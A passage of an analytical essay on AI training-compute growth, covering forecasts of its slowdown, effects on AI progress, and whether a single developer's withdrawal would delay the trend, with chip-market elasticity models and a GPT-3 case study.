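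Epoch AI summarises the table as about one extra year of lead time for each tenfold increase. It thought OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of computing in 2025 and that this was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but by Epoch AI's rule, longer lead times would delay it until about 2035.

The five-year delay is the weakest part of the argument. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion is 1.8 tenfold increases, so by the one-year rule lead times would grow by less than two years. Epoch AI gets a longer delay by letting the extra time accumulate. The size of the effect is also uncertain. Elsewhere in the essay, Epoch AI estimates it at eight months per tenfold increase and considers four months plausible.

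The essay gives several reasons its forecast could be wrong, though Epoch AI still expected some slowdown. Investors might not need to wait for products if benchmarks became better at predicting a model's economic value. Construction can go faster than usual (one xAI data centre was finished in 122 days), and companies can apply for permits before they have the funding. Governments could speed things up if they wanted to badly enough, and automation might shorten construction further.

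The argument is also about a company's total compute. According to the essay, developers could keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for one or two more years by using a larger share of that total for the final training run.

### Spending and construction in 2026

Investors have shown no sign of hesitating in 2026. According to Epoch AI, total capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of the world's economic output. The largest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year. Greg Brockman testified that OpenAI would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. That increase is well above the 2.2-fold trend in the lead-time essay. The hourly price of renting a chip has also risen by about 30% this year, which suggests that buyers want more computing than the industry can supply.

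This is only a partial test. If large data centres take two or three years to build, companies committed to much of the capacity arriving in 2026 before 2025, and any slowdown would show up later. Construction schedules are therefore better evidence. Epoch AI found that the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, rising from 80,000 H100-equivalents to 760,000 by May 2026. SpaceX's Colossus 2 was due to reach 1.1 million in July. In the plans Epoch AI has found, no site passes two million until October 2027, and Meta's Hyperion reaches 3.7 million in January 2028. The capacity of the largest data centre would then double only every ten months from July 2026 to January 2028.

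That could be an early effect of longer lead times, or Epoch AI may not yet know of every site. Hyperion is evidence against long delays, because its current schedule is about two years ahead of the lead-time essay's projection of late 2029 or 2030. However, the two dates may refer to different stages of the project.

Chip sales are also hard to interpret. Epoch AI found signs that their growth had slowed further since 2024, but the change was not statistically significant, and buyers may have been waiting for Nvidia's next generation of chips. But Google's chip shipments, measured in computing power, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

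Money becomes a harder limit if the leading developers use up the rest of the world's supply of computing. Chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so 70% more spending buys roughly 2.2 times as much new computing. Epoch AI calculates that the industry would have to more than double its spending every year for computing to keep growing fourfold annually. Annual spending of $1 trillion would reach $8 trillion after three doublings, or nearly 8% of the world's current output. Epoch AI thinks this could happen only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth. If spending stayed flat, the stock of computing would keep growing for years, but more and more slowly.

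### Earlier forecasts that the trend would end

People have predicted the end of the trend since shortly after OpenAI described it. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) was the first detailed attempt. Compute was then growing about tenfold a year, while the price of computing fell tenfold every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of the largest experiment would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Carey put AlphaGo Zero's cost at about $10 million and assumed that a private company could spend at most $20 billion on one experiment, roughly the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google. Spending would reach that limit, a 2,000-fold increase, in about 3.5 to 4.5 years. The US government could spend $200 billion, or 1% of national output, which would extend the trend to five or six years. Specialised chips that cut costs a thousandfold might add three or four more.

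Carey presented these figures as upper bounds, and the trend did end within them, but long before training became too expensive for it to continue. GPT-3 cost less than AlphaGo Zero by outside estimates, and even GPT-6 Astra probably cost a small fraction of $20 billion. Brockman's forecast was worse than Carey's. According to Carey, Brockman told a US congressional committee in 2018 that the trend would continue for another five years on proven hardware.

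Lohn and Musser (2022), of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, made a similar calculation in a report also called *AI and Compute*. At the prices of the time, by May 2023 a run on OpenAI's trend line would cost as much as the search for the Higgs boson, and by June 2026 it would cost more than the US economy produces in a year. If compute per dollar doubled every two years, the second date would move only to May 2027. Chips would run out sooner, because by the end of 2025 one run would need every AI chip in every data centre for three years. Even if the chip supply were ten times larger than estimated, that point would come only a year later. Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would break within two to three years, if it hadn't already.

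*AI and Compute* correctly predicted that training compute would fall below its earlier trend line. That line put the largest run at the end of 2021 at just over a million petaflop/s-days, or about 9 × 10^25 FLOP, and by the available estimates no model used that much before 2025. The paper was less accurate about what would follow. It predicted that future progress would rest far more on efficiency than on large increases in compute, and described communication between chips as arguably the main obstacle to larger models. The largest system it described used 4,480 chips. In the five years after that model appeared, the compute of the largest run grew more than 1,000-fold, about fourfold a year, and OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on 100,000 chips. A later CSET brief, *Summary of Scaling AI*, still judged that demand for the largest models was slowing.

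The mistake in both cases was to treat the end of a doubling every 3.4 months as strong evidence about slower growth. Compute that grows fivefold a year reaches the same limits years later, and small reductions in the growth rate delay that point considerably.

*Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* examined whether training compute could physically keep growing about fourfold a year. Epoch AI estimated the largest training run that each of four constraints would allow by 2030.

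| Constraint | Largest run by 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power, across many US data centres | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chip production | 1 × 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | 3 × 10^30 to 1 × 10^32 |

Latency matters because a model must process its training data in a long sequence of steps, each of which takes some minimum time. Developers can process more data in each step, but beyond a certain amount this helps less and less. Epoch AI expected power to be the first constraint and concluded that a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP was probably feasible if someone was willing to spend hundreds of billions of dollars.

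The forecast of 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2030 is still within reach. Starting from almost 10^27 FLOP in September 2026, compute would have to grow about 3.4-fold a year. Threefold growth would give about 1.1 × 10^29. Power has so far been easier to obtain than the study assumed. It projected about 30 gigawatts for AI data centres in the United States by 2030, of which the largest company might have a third. OpenAI alone had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and, according to Epoch AI, internally forecasts a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts for 2027.

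Epoch AI's 2025 report *AI in 2030* again found that the trends could continue until 2030. It listed the most likely reasons they might not as a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and the automation of AI research. The lead-time essay from the same year predicted a slowdown, so Epoch AI's researchers have not settled the question.

### What slower growth would do to AI progress

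Many readers took OpenAI's 2018 analysis as a sign that very capable systems would arrive sooner than expected. Garfinkel, in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, pointed out that it supports the opposite conclusion at least as well. Observers already knew how much AI had improved, so learning that compute had grown faster than they thought should lead them to conclude that each increase had achieved less. They should also expect the growth to end sooner. Together, these suggest that progress will slow and that AI will be less advanced than people expected when it does. Researchers in other fields usually reason this way. For example, when drug companies spend far more on research for the same number of new drugs, people see a problem.

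Garfinkel also considered the reply that if human-level abilities require some fixed amount of compute, faster growth means reaching that threshold sooner. But it is hard to know where the threshold lies. Carey collected estimates of the compute needed to simulate a human brain for 18 years, and they ranged from 200 to 7 × 10^13 petaflop/s-days. GPT-6 Astra's training used roughly 11 million petaflop/s-days, which is above the median estimate of 7 million. Because the estimates span more than eleven orders of magnitude, we can learn little from passing the median.

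*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much a slowdown in compute growth would affect AI progress. It measures progress by time horizon, a metric from the evaluation organisation METR. An AI system's time horizon is how long humans take to do the software tasks that the system can complete with a given reliability. At 50% reliability, the horizon doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

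Their model has two parts. The time horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms A, and algorithms improve through experiments, which use compute E:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ.

The exponent β describes how much harder new ideas become to find, and λ how much extra experiments help. After a while, algorithmic efficiency grows at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If experiments and training keep constant shares of research compute, and horizon and compute have both grown at steady rates, then

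growth of horizon = c × growth of research compute,

where c is a constant and growth rates are logarithmic. Halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

To forecast the length of tasks AI systems can complete, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, which imply that growth will slow from about 2028. AI systems would then complete month-long tasks at 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if compute kept growing at its old pace. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them would happen after growth slows.

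The result assumes, among other things, that the relationship between compute and horizon stays the same as models grow. The researchers tested this on two families of openly available models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose developers varied the compute and kept the algorithms nearly constant. A single slope explained 91% of the remaining variation, but the trend flattened somewhat at the top. If returns to compute do diminish in this way, the delays grow, and the delay for week-long tasks rises from two years to seven.

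The model also covers all research compute, including experiments as well as the final training run. The researchers put λ/β at about 0.95, so experiments count almost as much as training. If compute for final runs grew more slowly but compute for experiments kept growing at the same pace, progress would slow about half as much as in the main forecast. Spending on experiments could therefore offset some of the slower growth in the largest runs since 2023.

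The most doubtful assumption is that only compute limits algorithmic progress. Whitfill and colleagues checked what happens if human researchers matter too. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth would still cut horizon growth by about 45%. But they left out the possibility that AI systems do enough of the research to speed it up.

Recent evidence suggests that something besides compute is now speeding up AI progress. METR (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that time horizons, measured on a partly new set of tasks, double about every 3.6 months, roughly twice the rate in the model. But OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025, and no estimate of the largest training runs shows a comparable acceleration. If AI systems are doing more of the research, slower growth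 in compute would delay progress by less than the model predicts.

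## The argument that one actor makes little difference

Limits on chips, power and money affect every developer at once. It is harder to say what would happen if only one developer, investor or researcher stopped. The argument that it would hardly matter has four premises:

1. Several developers have similar reasons to train ever larger models.
2. They buy chips, electricity and cloud computing on shared markets, so whatever one of them gives up, another can buy.
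3. They learn from one another, so an idea that one of them never develops soon comes from someone else.
4. Training compute grows exponentially, so continued growth soon makes up for a one-time loss.

If all this is true, the departure of one actor delays the trend a little and leaves its growth rate unchanged.

The claim that losing one actor would cause only a small delay rests on different premises from the claim that the growth rate would stay the same. Shared markets and shared knowledge are reasons to expect a small delay, because they let other developers fill most of the gap. The growth rate stays the same only if the remaining developers keep raising their spending as fast as before, which depends on their incentives. Compute has grown at similar rates at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, but they may have copied one another. Exponential growth alone supports neither claim. It lets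 us convert a loss of compute into a loss of time, but an exponential trend can still speed up or slow down.

### How long a setback lasts

Suppose that the compute of the largest training run follows

C(t) = C₀ × 2^(t/d),

where d is the doubling time. Some event then divides compute by k, and growth continues at the old rate. Compute is back at its earlier level after x months, when 2^(x/d) = k. Taking logarithms gives

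delay = d × log₂ k.

Every later milestone is delayed by the same amount. The table uses Epoch AI's doubling time of 5.2 months and a longer one of about 7.6 months, which the largest known runs since GPT-4 suggest.

| Fall in frontier compute | k | Delay at 5.2 months | Delay at 7.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11 | 0.8 months | 1.2 months |
| Half | 2 | 5.2 months | 7.6 months |
| Nine-tenths | 10 | 17 months | 25 months |

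At the faster pace, even a very large loss therefore causes a delay of less than a year and a half. The same loss causes a longer delay when growth is slower.

A lasting fall in the growth rate delays later milestones by more than earlier ones. If growth slows from fivefold to fourfold a year, a milestone that was five years away arrives ten months late, and one that was ten years away arrives nineteen months late.

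For the record-holding developer, k depends on the runner-up. If the largest run used twice as much compute as the second largest, the record without it would be half as high, and k would be 2. A developer whose runs are never the largest has no direct effect on the record.

### What happens to the chips a buyer gives up

When a large buyer leaves the chip market, demand falls and so does the price. Other buyers then purchase more, and chip makers produce less. The effect on the world total depends on two elasticities. The supply elasticity, η, is the percentage by which makers raise output when the price rises by 1%. The size of the demand elasticity, e, is the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases in response to the same increase.

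Prest, Fell and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the Emissions Reductions from Supply-side Fossil Fuel Interventions*, derived a formula for the reverse case, in which someone closes an oil field and other producers make up part of the loss. The derivation for a departing buyer is similar. Let s be the buyer's share of the market and x the proportional change in price. Supply changes by ηx. Demand changes by −s, because the buyer has left, and by −ex, because the others respond to the price. Supply and demand must still match, so

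ηx = −s − ex, which gives x = −s / (η + e).

The total quantity sold therefore falls by

s × η / (η + e),

and the other buyers take up a share e / (η + e) of what the departing buyer would have bought.

The next table applies this to a buyer with 20% of the market and a demand elasticity of 1. It converts the loss into a delay on the assumption that chip sales keep growing at their recent rate of 2.5-fold a year, or doubling every 9.1 months.

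| | Supply elasticity 0.2 | Supply elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in price | 17% | 7% |
| Share of the buyer's chips that others take | 83% | 33% |
| Fall in total chips sold | 3% | 13% |
| Delay to world chip sales | about two weeks | almost two months |

If nobody took up the chips, the delay would be about three months. The formula is exact only for small changes, but curves with constant elasticities give similar falls of 3.7% and 13.8%.

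All the elasticities are assumptions. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) estimated short-run demand elasticities just above one for the use of language models. This gives the demand elasticity used here some support, but developers also buy chips for research and training. If the demand elasticity were 0.5 instead of 1, sales would fall by 6% with the low supply elasticity and 16% with the high one.

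### Why replacement weakens with time

The supply elasticity depends mainly on how long chipmakers have to adjust. Over a few months, they can sell only what their factories already produce, so the elasticity is close to zero and nearly all the chips a departing buyer would have bought go to someone else. Over the two to five years it takes to expand or build chip factories, lower prices and fewer orders lead chipmakers to build less, so the world ends up with fewer chips.

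In a 2026 example of the short-run effect, one developer gave up the use of its chips and a rival took them over. According to Epoch AI, xAI agreed to rent Anthropic all of its Colossus 1 data centre, which has the computing power of about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. But xAI was staying in the market and planned to expand Colossus 2 at the same time, so the deal doesn't show how many chips would have been produced without xAI.

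Prest and colleagues' central estimates are that leaving a barrel of oil in the ground prevents emissions equal to 40–50% of that barrel's. They reject the claim, made by some people, that every barrel left in the ground is produced elsewhere. Such "perfect substitution" would require consumers to ignore prices entirely or producers to supply any amount at a fixed price. Prest and colleagues recommend using long-run elasticities for these calculations, because short-run ones are often indistinguishable from zero.

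If one company stopped buying chips, other buyers would take all the chips it gave up only if supply were fixed or if they would buy any number of chips for a tiny discount. Supply could realistically stay fixed for a year or so, but not for a decade. The market argument is therefore more convincing about the next few training runs than about the long-run trend.

### How much the largest developers use

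A buyer with 20% of the market is larger than any single AI developer. Epoch AI has estimated how much computing power five developers used for research, training and serving customers at the end of 2025. The last column compares each estimate with the 16 million H100-equivalents that were probably running worldwide.

| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% interval | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
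| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 6% |
| xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 4% |
| All five | 6.13 million | | 38% |

If only 12 million were running, OpenAI's share would be 15% and the five together would have about half. OpenAI and Anthropic together have close to the 20% used in the example. If the share were OpenAI's 11% alone, world chip sales would fall by 2% or 7%, which would mean a delay of between a week and a month.

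Some of these estimates are firmer than others. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) also estimates OpenAI's total from the company's cloud spending and reaches nearly the same figure, 1.64 million. The OpenAI figure leaves out the chips on which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, which could raise it by as much as 25%. The Anthropic figure relies mainly on a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for its own investors.

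Strictly, the formula should use a buyer's share of new purchases, not its share of the chips already running. For OpenAI the two shares are similar. It added about 1.36 million H100-equivalents in 2025, equal to about a tenth of the roughly 13 million that companies bought worldwide that year.

### A market with few buyers

Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips. The buyers are mostly a few large cloud companies. Epoch AI reports that Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle control about two-thirds of the world's AI computing power. Google alone owns about a quarter. With s = 0.25, the formula gives a fall in sales of 4% or 17%, still assuming every other buyer responds only to the price.

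That assumption is doubtful when a handful of companies follow one another's plans closely. If one of them cut its spending, the others might decide that they had been too optimistic and cut theirs too. They might also see a chance to win its customers and spend more. Both possibilities fit into the formula with one more number, c. For each chip the first company stops ordering, let the others change their orders by c chips in the same direction at an unchanged price. Total sales then fall by

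s × (1 + c) × η / (η + e).

If c is −1, the rivals' extra orders offset the cut completely. If c is above e/η, the world total falls by more than the first company's own purchases. With a demand elasticity of 1 and a supply elasticity of 2, this happens when c exceeds 0.5, that is, when rivals cancel more than one chip for every two that the first company cancels. With a supply elasticity of 0.2, c would have to exceed 5, since other buyers would soon take the cheap chips. Copying therefore matters most over several years, once factories can adjust.

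There is some evidence that c is negative and some that it is positive. Demirer and colleagues found frequent turnover among the leading language models and their developers, and no model that dominates across all uses. If a developer closed, its customers could therefore probably switch to another, which would then have more revenue to spend on chips, making c negative. Copying among developers would make c positive. Epoch AI credits OpenAI with starting the boom in AI computing by launching ChatGPT in 2022, even though OpenAI uses only a small part of all AI computing.

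If leaders influence their rivals, a leader's market share is a poor measure of its importance. A company that buys a tenth of the world's chips could matter much more or much less than that share suggests.

### Ideas that spread between developers

An actor can also affect the trend by having an idea that makes larger training runs worthwhile. Such ideas spread quickly. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes how a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the structure of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other developers released their own within months. One of these, DeepSeek-R1, took an estimated 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. A very rough guess for o1 is about ten times as much.

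Developers learn from published papers, from employees who change jobs, and from one another's models. A developer can have a rival's model write many answers and then train its own model on them, a technique often called distillation. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can cut the compute needed for broadly similar abilities several-fold. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distill DeepSeek-R1 into smaller models, and MiniMax may have collected around 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude.

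It argues that copying is unlikely to make up for a tenfold difference in compute. A developer that knows exactly what to do still needs months to complete its own training run, and the leader keeps advancing in the meantime. Leaders also copy from followers, so copying doesn't consistently narrow the gap. Some capability is also lost when it is copied into a much smaller model. On a mathematics competition, DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8%, a model distilled from it with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%.

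Therefore, only developers with similar resources can take a leader's place right away. The five developers in the table above have computing power within a factor of three of one another, so each has plausible substitutes. The smaller Chinese companies are much further behind. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025) explain in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that smaller developers eventually catch up. Better chips and algorithms let more developers reach any given level of performance, but they also let the biggest spenders reach higher levels, so the biggest spenders usually reach new abilities first. If chips and algorithms together make each dollar go four times as far every year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget needs about 20 months to match what the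 leader can do today. This is fairly close to a case the paper cites, in which the company Mosaic said two years after GPT-3 that it could reach the same performance for a tenth of the price.

All this evidence concerns how fast others follow once someone has succeeded. Reasoning models spread within months partly because OpenAI had shown that the approach worked, so other developers could invest in it with much less risk. Without OpenAI, they might have found the method just as soon, or years later, and how fast they copied o1 isn't evidence for either. Fast copying gives the first mover more influence in one respect, because its success changes what everyone else does.

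### Whether an early push compounds

In *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (February 2023), the AI safety company Conjecture argued that small contributions to AI progress can have large effects. It was partly responding to the researcher Paul Christiano, who had argued that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method for training models on people's ratings of their answers, had sped up AI only slightly, partly because others would have developed it anyway. Conjecture replied that few researchers work at the cutting edge, so even obvious ideas can go unused for years. It added that raising an exponential curve slightly early on can have large consequences later, and drew a chart in which a small early increase made dangerous AI arrive much sooner.

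Commenters on Conjecture's post objected to the chart. The "small" push in it brought the danger point closer by a third to a half of the time that remained. One commenter set out the mathematics. If progress C grows in proportion to its current level, so that

dC/dt = kC,

then someone who advances the field by a month brings every later milestone forward by a month, and compounding adds nothing. Another summed this up in the discussion of Conjecture's post as "Exponentials are memoryless."

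Conjecture answered with the example of a discovery that attracts an extra $2 billion of investment. If that sum grows 20% a year, it adds far more than $2 billion after ten years. This is true, as it would reach $12.4 billion. But if total investment started at $100 billion and grew at the same rate, the extra money would be 2% of the total at both dates. It would put investment nearly six weeks ahead of schedule in both the first year and the tenth.

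The objection to the chart applies to any growth, exponential or not, whose pace depends only on how far the field has come. A push moves the field to a later point on the same curve, so every later milestone arrives earlier by exactly the time the field would have needed to reach that point unaided. One commenter suggested that compounding might matter if growth were hyperbolic, with each doubling faster than the last. A doubling achieved early would then save more time than one achieved late, but the time saved still wouldn't grow afterwards.

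An early push can save less time than this if progress also depends on things that the push speeds up less. One commenter guessed that making AI look a year more advanced would bring later milestones forward by only about half a year, because investment, chip production and the training of new researchers would not speed up as much. Compute, for example, depends on chip factories, which would not be finished a year sooner just because people became enthusiastic about AI a year sooner.

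A researcher at AI Impacts, a project that studies the pace of AI progress, offered some evidence against this discount. In data on past advances in AI and other technologies, a large advance did not seem to slow the progress that followed, so its full effect would have lasted. The work was unpublished and preliminary, and it used a small dataset and no rigorous statistics.

An early push saves more and more time only if it changes the growth rate itself. A demonstration would do this if it persuaded investors to raise their budgets faster every year, but not if it only persuaded them to make next year's investment now. Conjecture did mention a way the growth rate could change, in which more impressive models attract more attention and money, but its chart and its $2 billion example show only a one-time advance.

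### One actor's effect and everyone's effect

Conjecture also warned that if every safety researcher dismissed their own contribution as small, the contributions "would quickly add up." The combined effect could be large even if each individual effect is small, but it still has to be estimated.

One commenter tried to do this. The commenter assumed that safety researchers make up 1–10% of all AI researchers, and that their work advances AI's abilities a tenth as much as it would if that were their goal. Together they would then provide 0.1–1% of the research that advances AI. The commenter also thought that such research accounts for less than 30% of what speeds up AI, with the rest coming from cheaper compute, experience with products and other sources. On these numbers, even the whole group has little effect. But the commenter noted that many people in the field would say safety work advances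 AI's abilities just as much as work with that goal, and some would say good safety work advances them ten times as much. If the figure is ten, safety researchers would contribute 10–100% as much as all ordinary AI research, which would be a large joint effect.

The five largest developers have a much larger joint effect than their individual effects added together. Suppose each uses the same fraction of its computing power for its largest run. Without OpenAI, the largest run would be Google DeepMind's, which would be about 9% smaller. At a doubling time of 5.2 months, that is a delay of three weeks. Removing any one of the other four would not change the largest run at all, so the five individual delays add up to three weeks. If all five stopped and the next developer had a tenth of OpenAI's computing power, the delay would be 17 months. New companies could shorten it by buying the chips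 the five no longer used, but they would need time to hire staff and learn how to train such models.

The world total would change less. If all five, with a combined share of 38%, left the chip market, sales would fall by about 8% with a supply elasticity of 0.2 and 28% with an elasticity of 2. Most of the world's AI chips serve other users, many of whom would buy more at lower prices. These figures use constant-elasticity curves because the simpler formula is inaccurate for such a large change.

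Replacement also shrinks as more actors take part. *Quantifying supply-side climate policies* estimates that if only the members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, imposed an extra royalty on oil producers, producers elsewhere would offset 47–73% of the resulting cut in emissions. A worldwide royalty would leave no producers outside the policy to raise their output in response.

Buyers and sellers can reduce replacement further by acting together. *Partners, Not Rivals* (Prest 2022) explains that a cut in demand lowers the price, which encourages other consumers to buy more, while a cut in supply raises the price, which encourages other producers to sell more. If both cuts are the same size, the price doesn't change, so nobody else has a reason to change their plans. A group of developers that bought fewer chips would therefore have a much larger effect if chipmakers cut production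 by the same amount.

### Whether being replaceable is an excuse

Even if one person's departure would change nothing, taking part could still be wrong. MacAskill (2014), in *Replaceability, career choice, and making a difference*, argues that every moral theory should treat making a difference as important, and that it is often the main consideration in choosing a career. Replaceability then weakens both the case against a harmful job and the case for a helpful one, because someone else would do the same work. A developer that calls its effect on the growth of compute negligible because rivals would replace it should therefore ask whether those rivals would also have done the good it takes credit for.

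The difference one employee makes is hard to work out, because it depends on more than who would have taken the job instead. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference*, points out that the replacement would have left another job, which someone else would then fill, and so on along a chain. If a laboratory fills a vacancy by hiring from a rival, the rival has to look for another researcher. The field as a whole may end up with slightly fewer or less experienced people, much as the chip market ends up with slightly fewer chips.

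The careers organisation 80,000 Hours helped to popularise the idea of replaceability but later became more cautious about it. Its *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) says that people need to do a much more detailed analysis than they usually do to be confident in a claim of low impact. It suggests asking an employer what it would do if it couldn't hire you, and notes that people well suited to a job are probably not especially replaceable. By that standard, the researchers and executives with the most influence on AI have the least reason to assume that someone else would do the same.

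A small effect is also different from no effect. Suppose a chip maker adds a production line for every 100,000 chips that customers order. An order for 1,000 chips will usually change nothing, but it has about a 1% chance of triggering a new line, so on average it adds 1,000 chips. Someone who looks only at the most likely outcome would conclude that no small order matters, even though small orders together fill the whole factory.

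Some moral objections don't depend on how much difference a person makes. MacAskill considers two, one based on harm and one on integrity. Many people think it is worse to cause harm yourself than to let someone else cause the same harm. Many also think that people have reason not to act against their deepest commitments, even when refusing achieves nothing.

Philosophers have also asked whether people can share responsibility for harm that none of them causes alone. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined a thousand torturers who each press a button that increases the pain of a thousand victims by an amount too small to notice. Together, they leave the victims in agony. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm, even if it harms nobody by itself. If the growth of training compute turned out to be harmful, a developer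 could share responsibility for the result even if its rivals would have trained similar models without it. Otherwise, two equally capable rivals could each use the other as an excuse, and nobody would be responsible for what they both did.

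## Cases in which one company moved first

Nobody has measured how quickly rivals would make up for a missing AI developer, so delays calculated from elasticities depend on assumptions. Cases in which one company moved first provide a rough check on them. According to the replacement view, other companies were close behind, so the leader brought the next step forward by a few months and growth soon returned to its earlier trend. According to the opposing view, the others would have waited for years if the leader had not shown that larger models were worth the money. Under both views, rivals follow a leader quickly, and the disagreement is about when they would have moved without one.

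### GPT-3 and the models that followed

OpenAI published its GPT-3 paper on 28 May 2020. According to Patterson and colleagues, the model had ten times as many parameters as any earlier language model that used all its parameters on every token. If other companies were close behind, at least one should have had a similar training run planned by then, whereas if OpenAI was alone, the others should have started only after seeing its results.

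Four well-known models from other companies used more training compute than GPT-3:

| Model | Developer | Published | Months after GPT-3 | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | October 2021 | 16 | 8.6 × 10^23 | 2.7 |
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2021 | 18 | 5.5 × 10^23 | 1.7 |
| LaMDA | Google | January 2022 | 20 | 3.6 × 10^23 | 1.1 |
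| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | 22 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 8.0 |

The figures for Gopher and PaLM come from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). The figure for LaMDA, a conversational model, comes from its developers' own chip-time calculation in *LaMDA* (2022). *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) describes Megatron-Turing NLG, which had 530 billion parameters, as the largest model of its type. Microsoft had invested in OpenAI in 2019, so it was not a fully independent rival.

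Publication dates make the rivals look slower than they were. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) reports that DeepMind trained Gopher for 920 hours in November and December 2020. That is about 38 days, so the run began no later than 23 November. DeepMind passed GPT-3's compute about seven months after the GPT-3 paper, but the public learned of Gopher only a year later, through Fortune (2021) and other outlets. The gap between the two runs was somewhat longer than seven months because OpenAI trained GPT-3 before publishing the paper.

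The best-known argument that OpenAI was alone is Gwern Branwen's 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*. The hypothesis is that simple neural networks keep becoming more intelligent as developers make them larger and train them with more data and compute. Gwern thought that DeepMind and Google Brain, another of Google's research groups, had the hardware, money and people to build something like GPT-3 but didn't believe in the hypothesis. Google Brain wanted results it could soon use in products. DeepMind expected to invent the parts of an intelligent system one by one, and scaled up an algorithm only once it had shown promise on a hard problem. OpenAI had less money than DeepMind and, in Gwern's account, little to lose by betting on scale, because it could never have won with DeepMind's approach.

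A former DeepMind researcher gave a similar explanation in *Why didn't DeepMind build GPT3?*. DeepMind clearly had the ability and resources to build GPT-3. But unlike DeepMind's systems for Go and protein folding, GPT-3 didn't solve a defined problem, and nobody knew in advance how much training it would need to produce impressive results. DeepMind judged itself by papers in leading academic venues, so it was unlikely to take such a risk.

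Other companies also had the means to train GPT-3. It cost about $5 million in compute and perhaps $10 million in labour, according to *Are we in an AI overhang?*, an essay from July 2020. Google, Amazon and Microsoft were each spending about $20 billion a year on research and development, roughly 4,000 times the cost of the compute. DeepMind trained Gopher on 4,096 chips, which at the same speed could have done GPT-3's training computation in less than four weeks. By OpenAI's original count, DeepMind had already used half as much compute as GPT-3 on AlphaGo Zero in 2017, though mostly to simulate games.

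Companies that had the means to train a much larger model would not necessarily have done so. The July 2020 essay called it entirely plausible that a company would spend $1 billion or more right away to scale up GPT another hundredfold. Epoch AI estimates that the first model to use more than 100 times GPT-3's compute was Gemini Ultra, in December 2023. The delay supports Gwern's view that something other than money held companies back, although chip shortages and engineering problems may also have played a part.

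OpenAI's rivals were already training larger language models before GPT-3. OpenAI's GPT-2, from February 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters. Nvidia trained a language model with 8.3 billion in August 2019, and Microsoft presented Turing-NLG, with 17 billion, in February 2020. Within a year, companies other than OpenAI had built a model eleven times the size of GPT-2. At the same pace, one of them would have reached GPT-3's 175 billion parameters in early 2021, about eight months after OpenAI did.

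However, those models could also have given companies a reason to stop scaling up. Gwern thought at the time that their results showed the benefits of scale starting to shrink, and that companies might struggle to justify going beyond 100 billion parameters. GPT-3 showed that the benefits continued. If rivals had read their own results as Gwern did, they might have waited much longer than eight months.

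Gwern's test of rivals' interest turned out to be misleading. On 26 October 2020, 152 days after the GPT-3 paper, Gwern noted that no rival had produced a model larger than Turing-NLG. Within four weeks, DeepMind was training one with 280 billion parameters. This shows that DeepMind was willing to scale up, but not that it would have done so without GPT-3. The run started at least five months after OpenAI's paper, which may have been enough time to react to it.

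Attitudes changed after GPT-3. In May 2022, Gwern wrote in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that several organisations had built their own versions and that DeepMind and Google Brain were now prioritising scale. GPT-3 probably brought large language models forward by at least several months, and perhaps by years, but there is no sign that it raised the growth rate of training compute. PaLM, 22 months later, used eight times as much compute as GPT-3, which is threefold growth a year. Growth among the largest language models slowed to about fivefold a year around mid-2020, when GPT-3 appeared.

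### ChatGPT and the demand for chips

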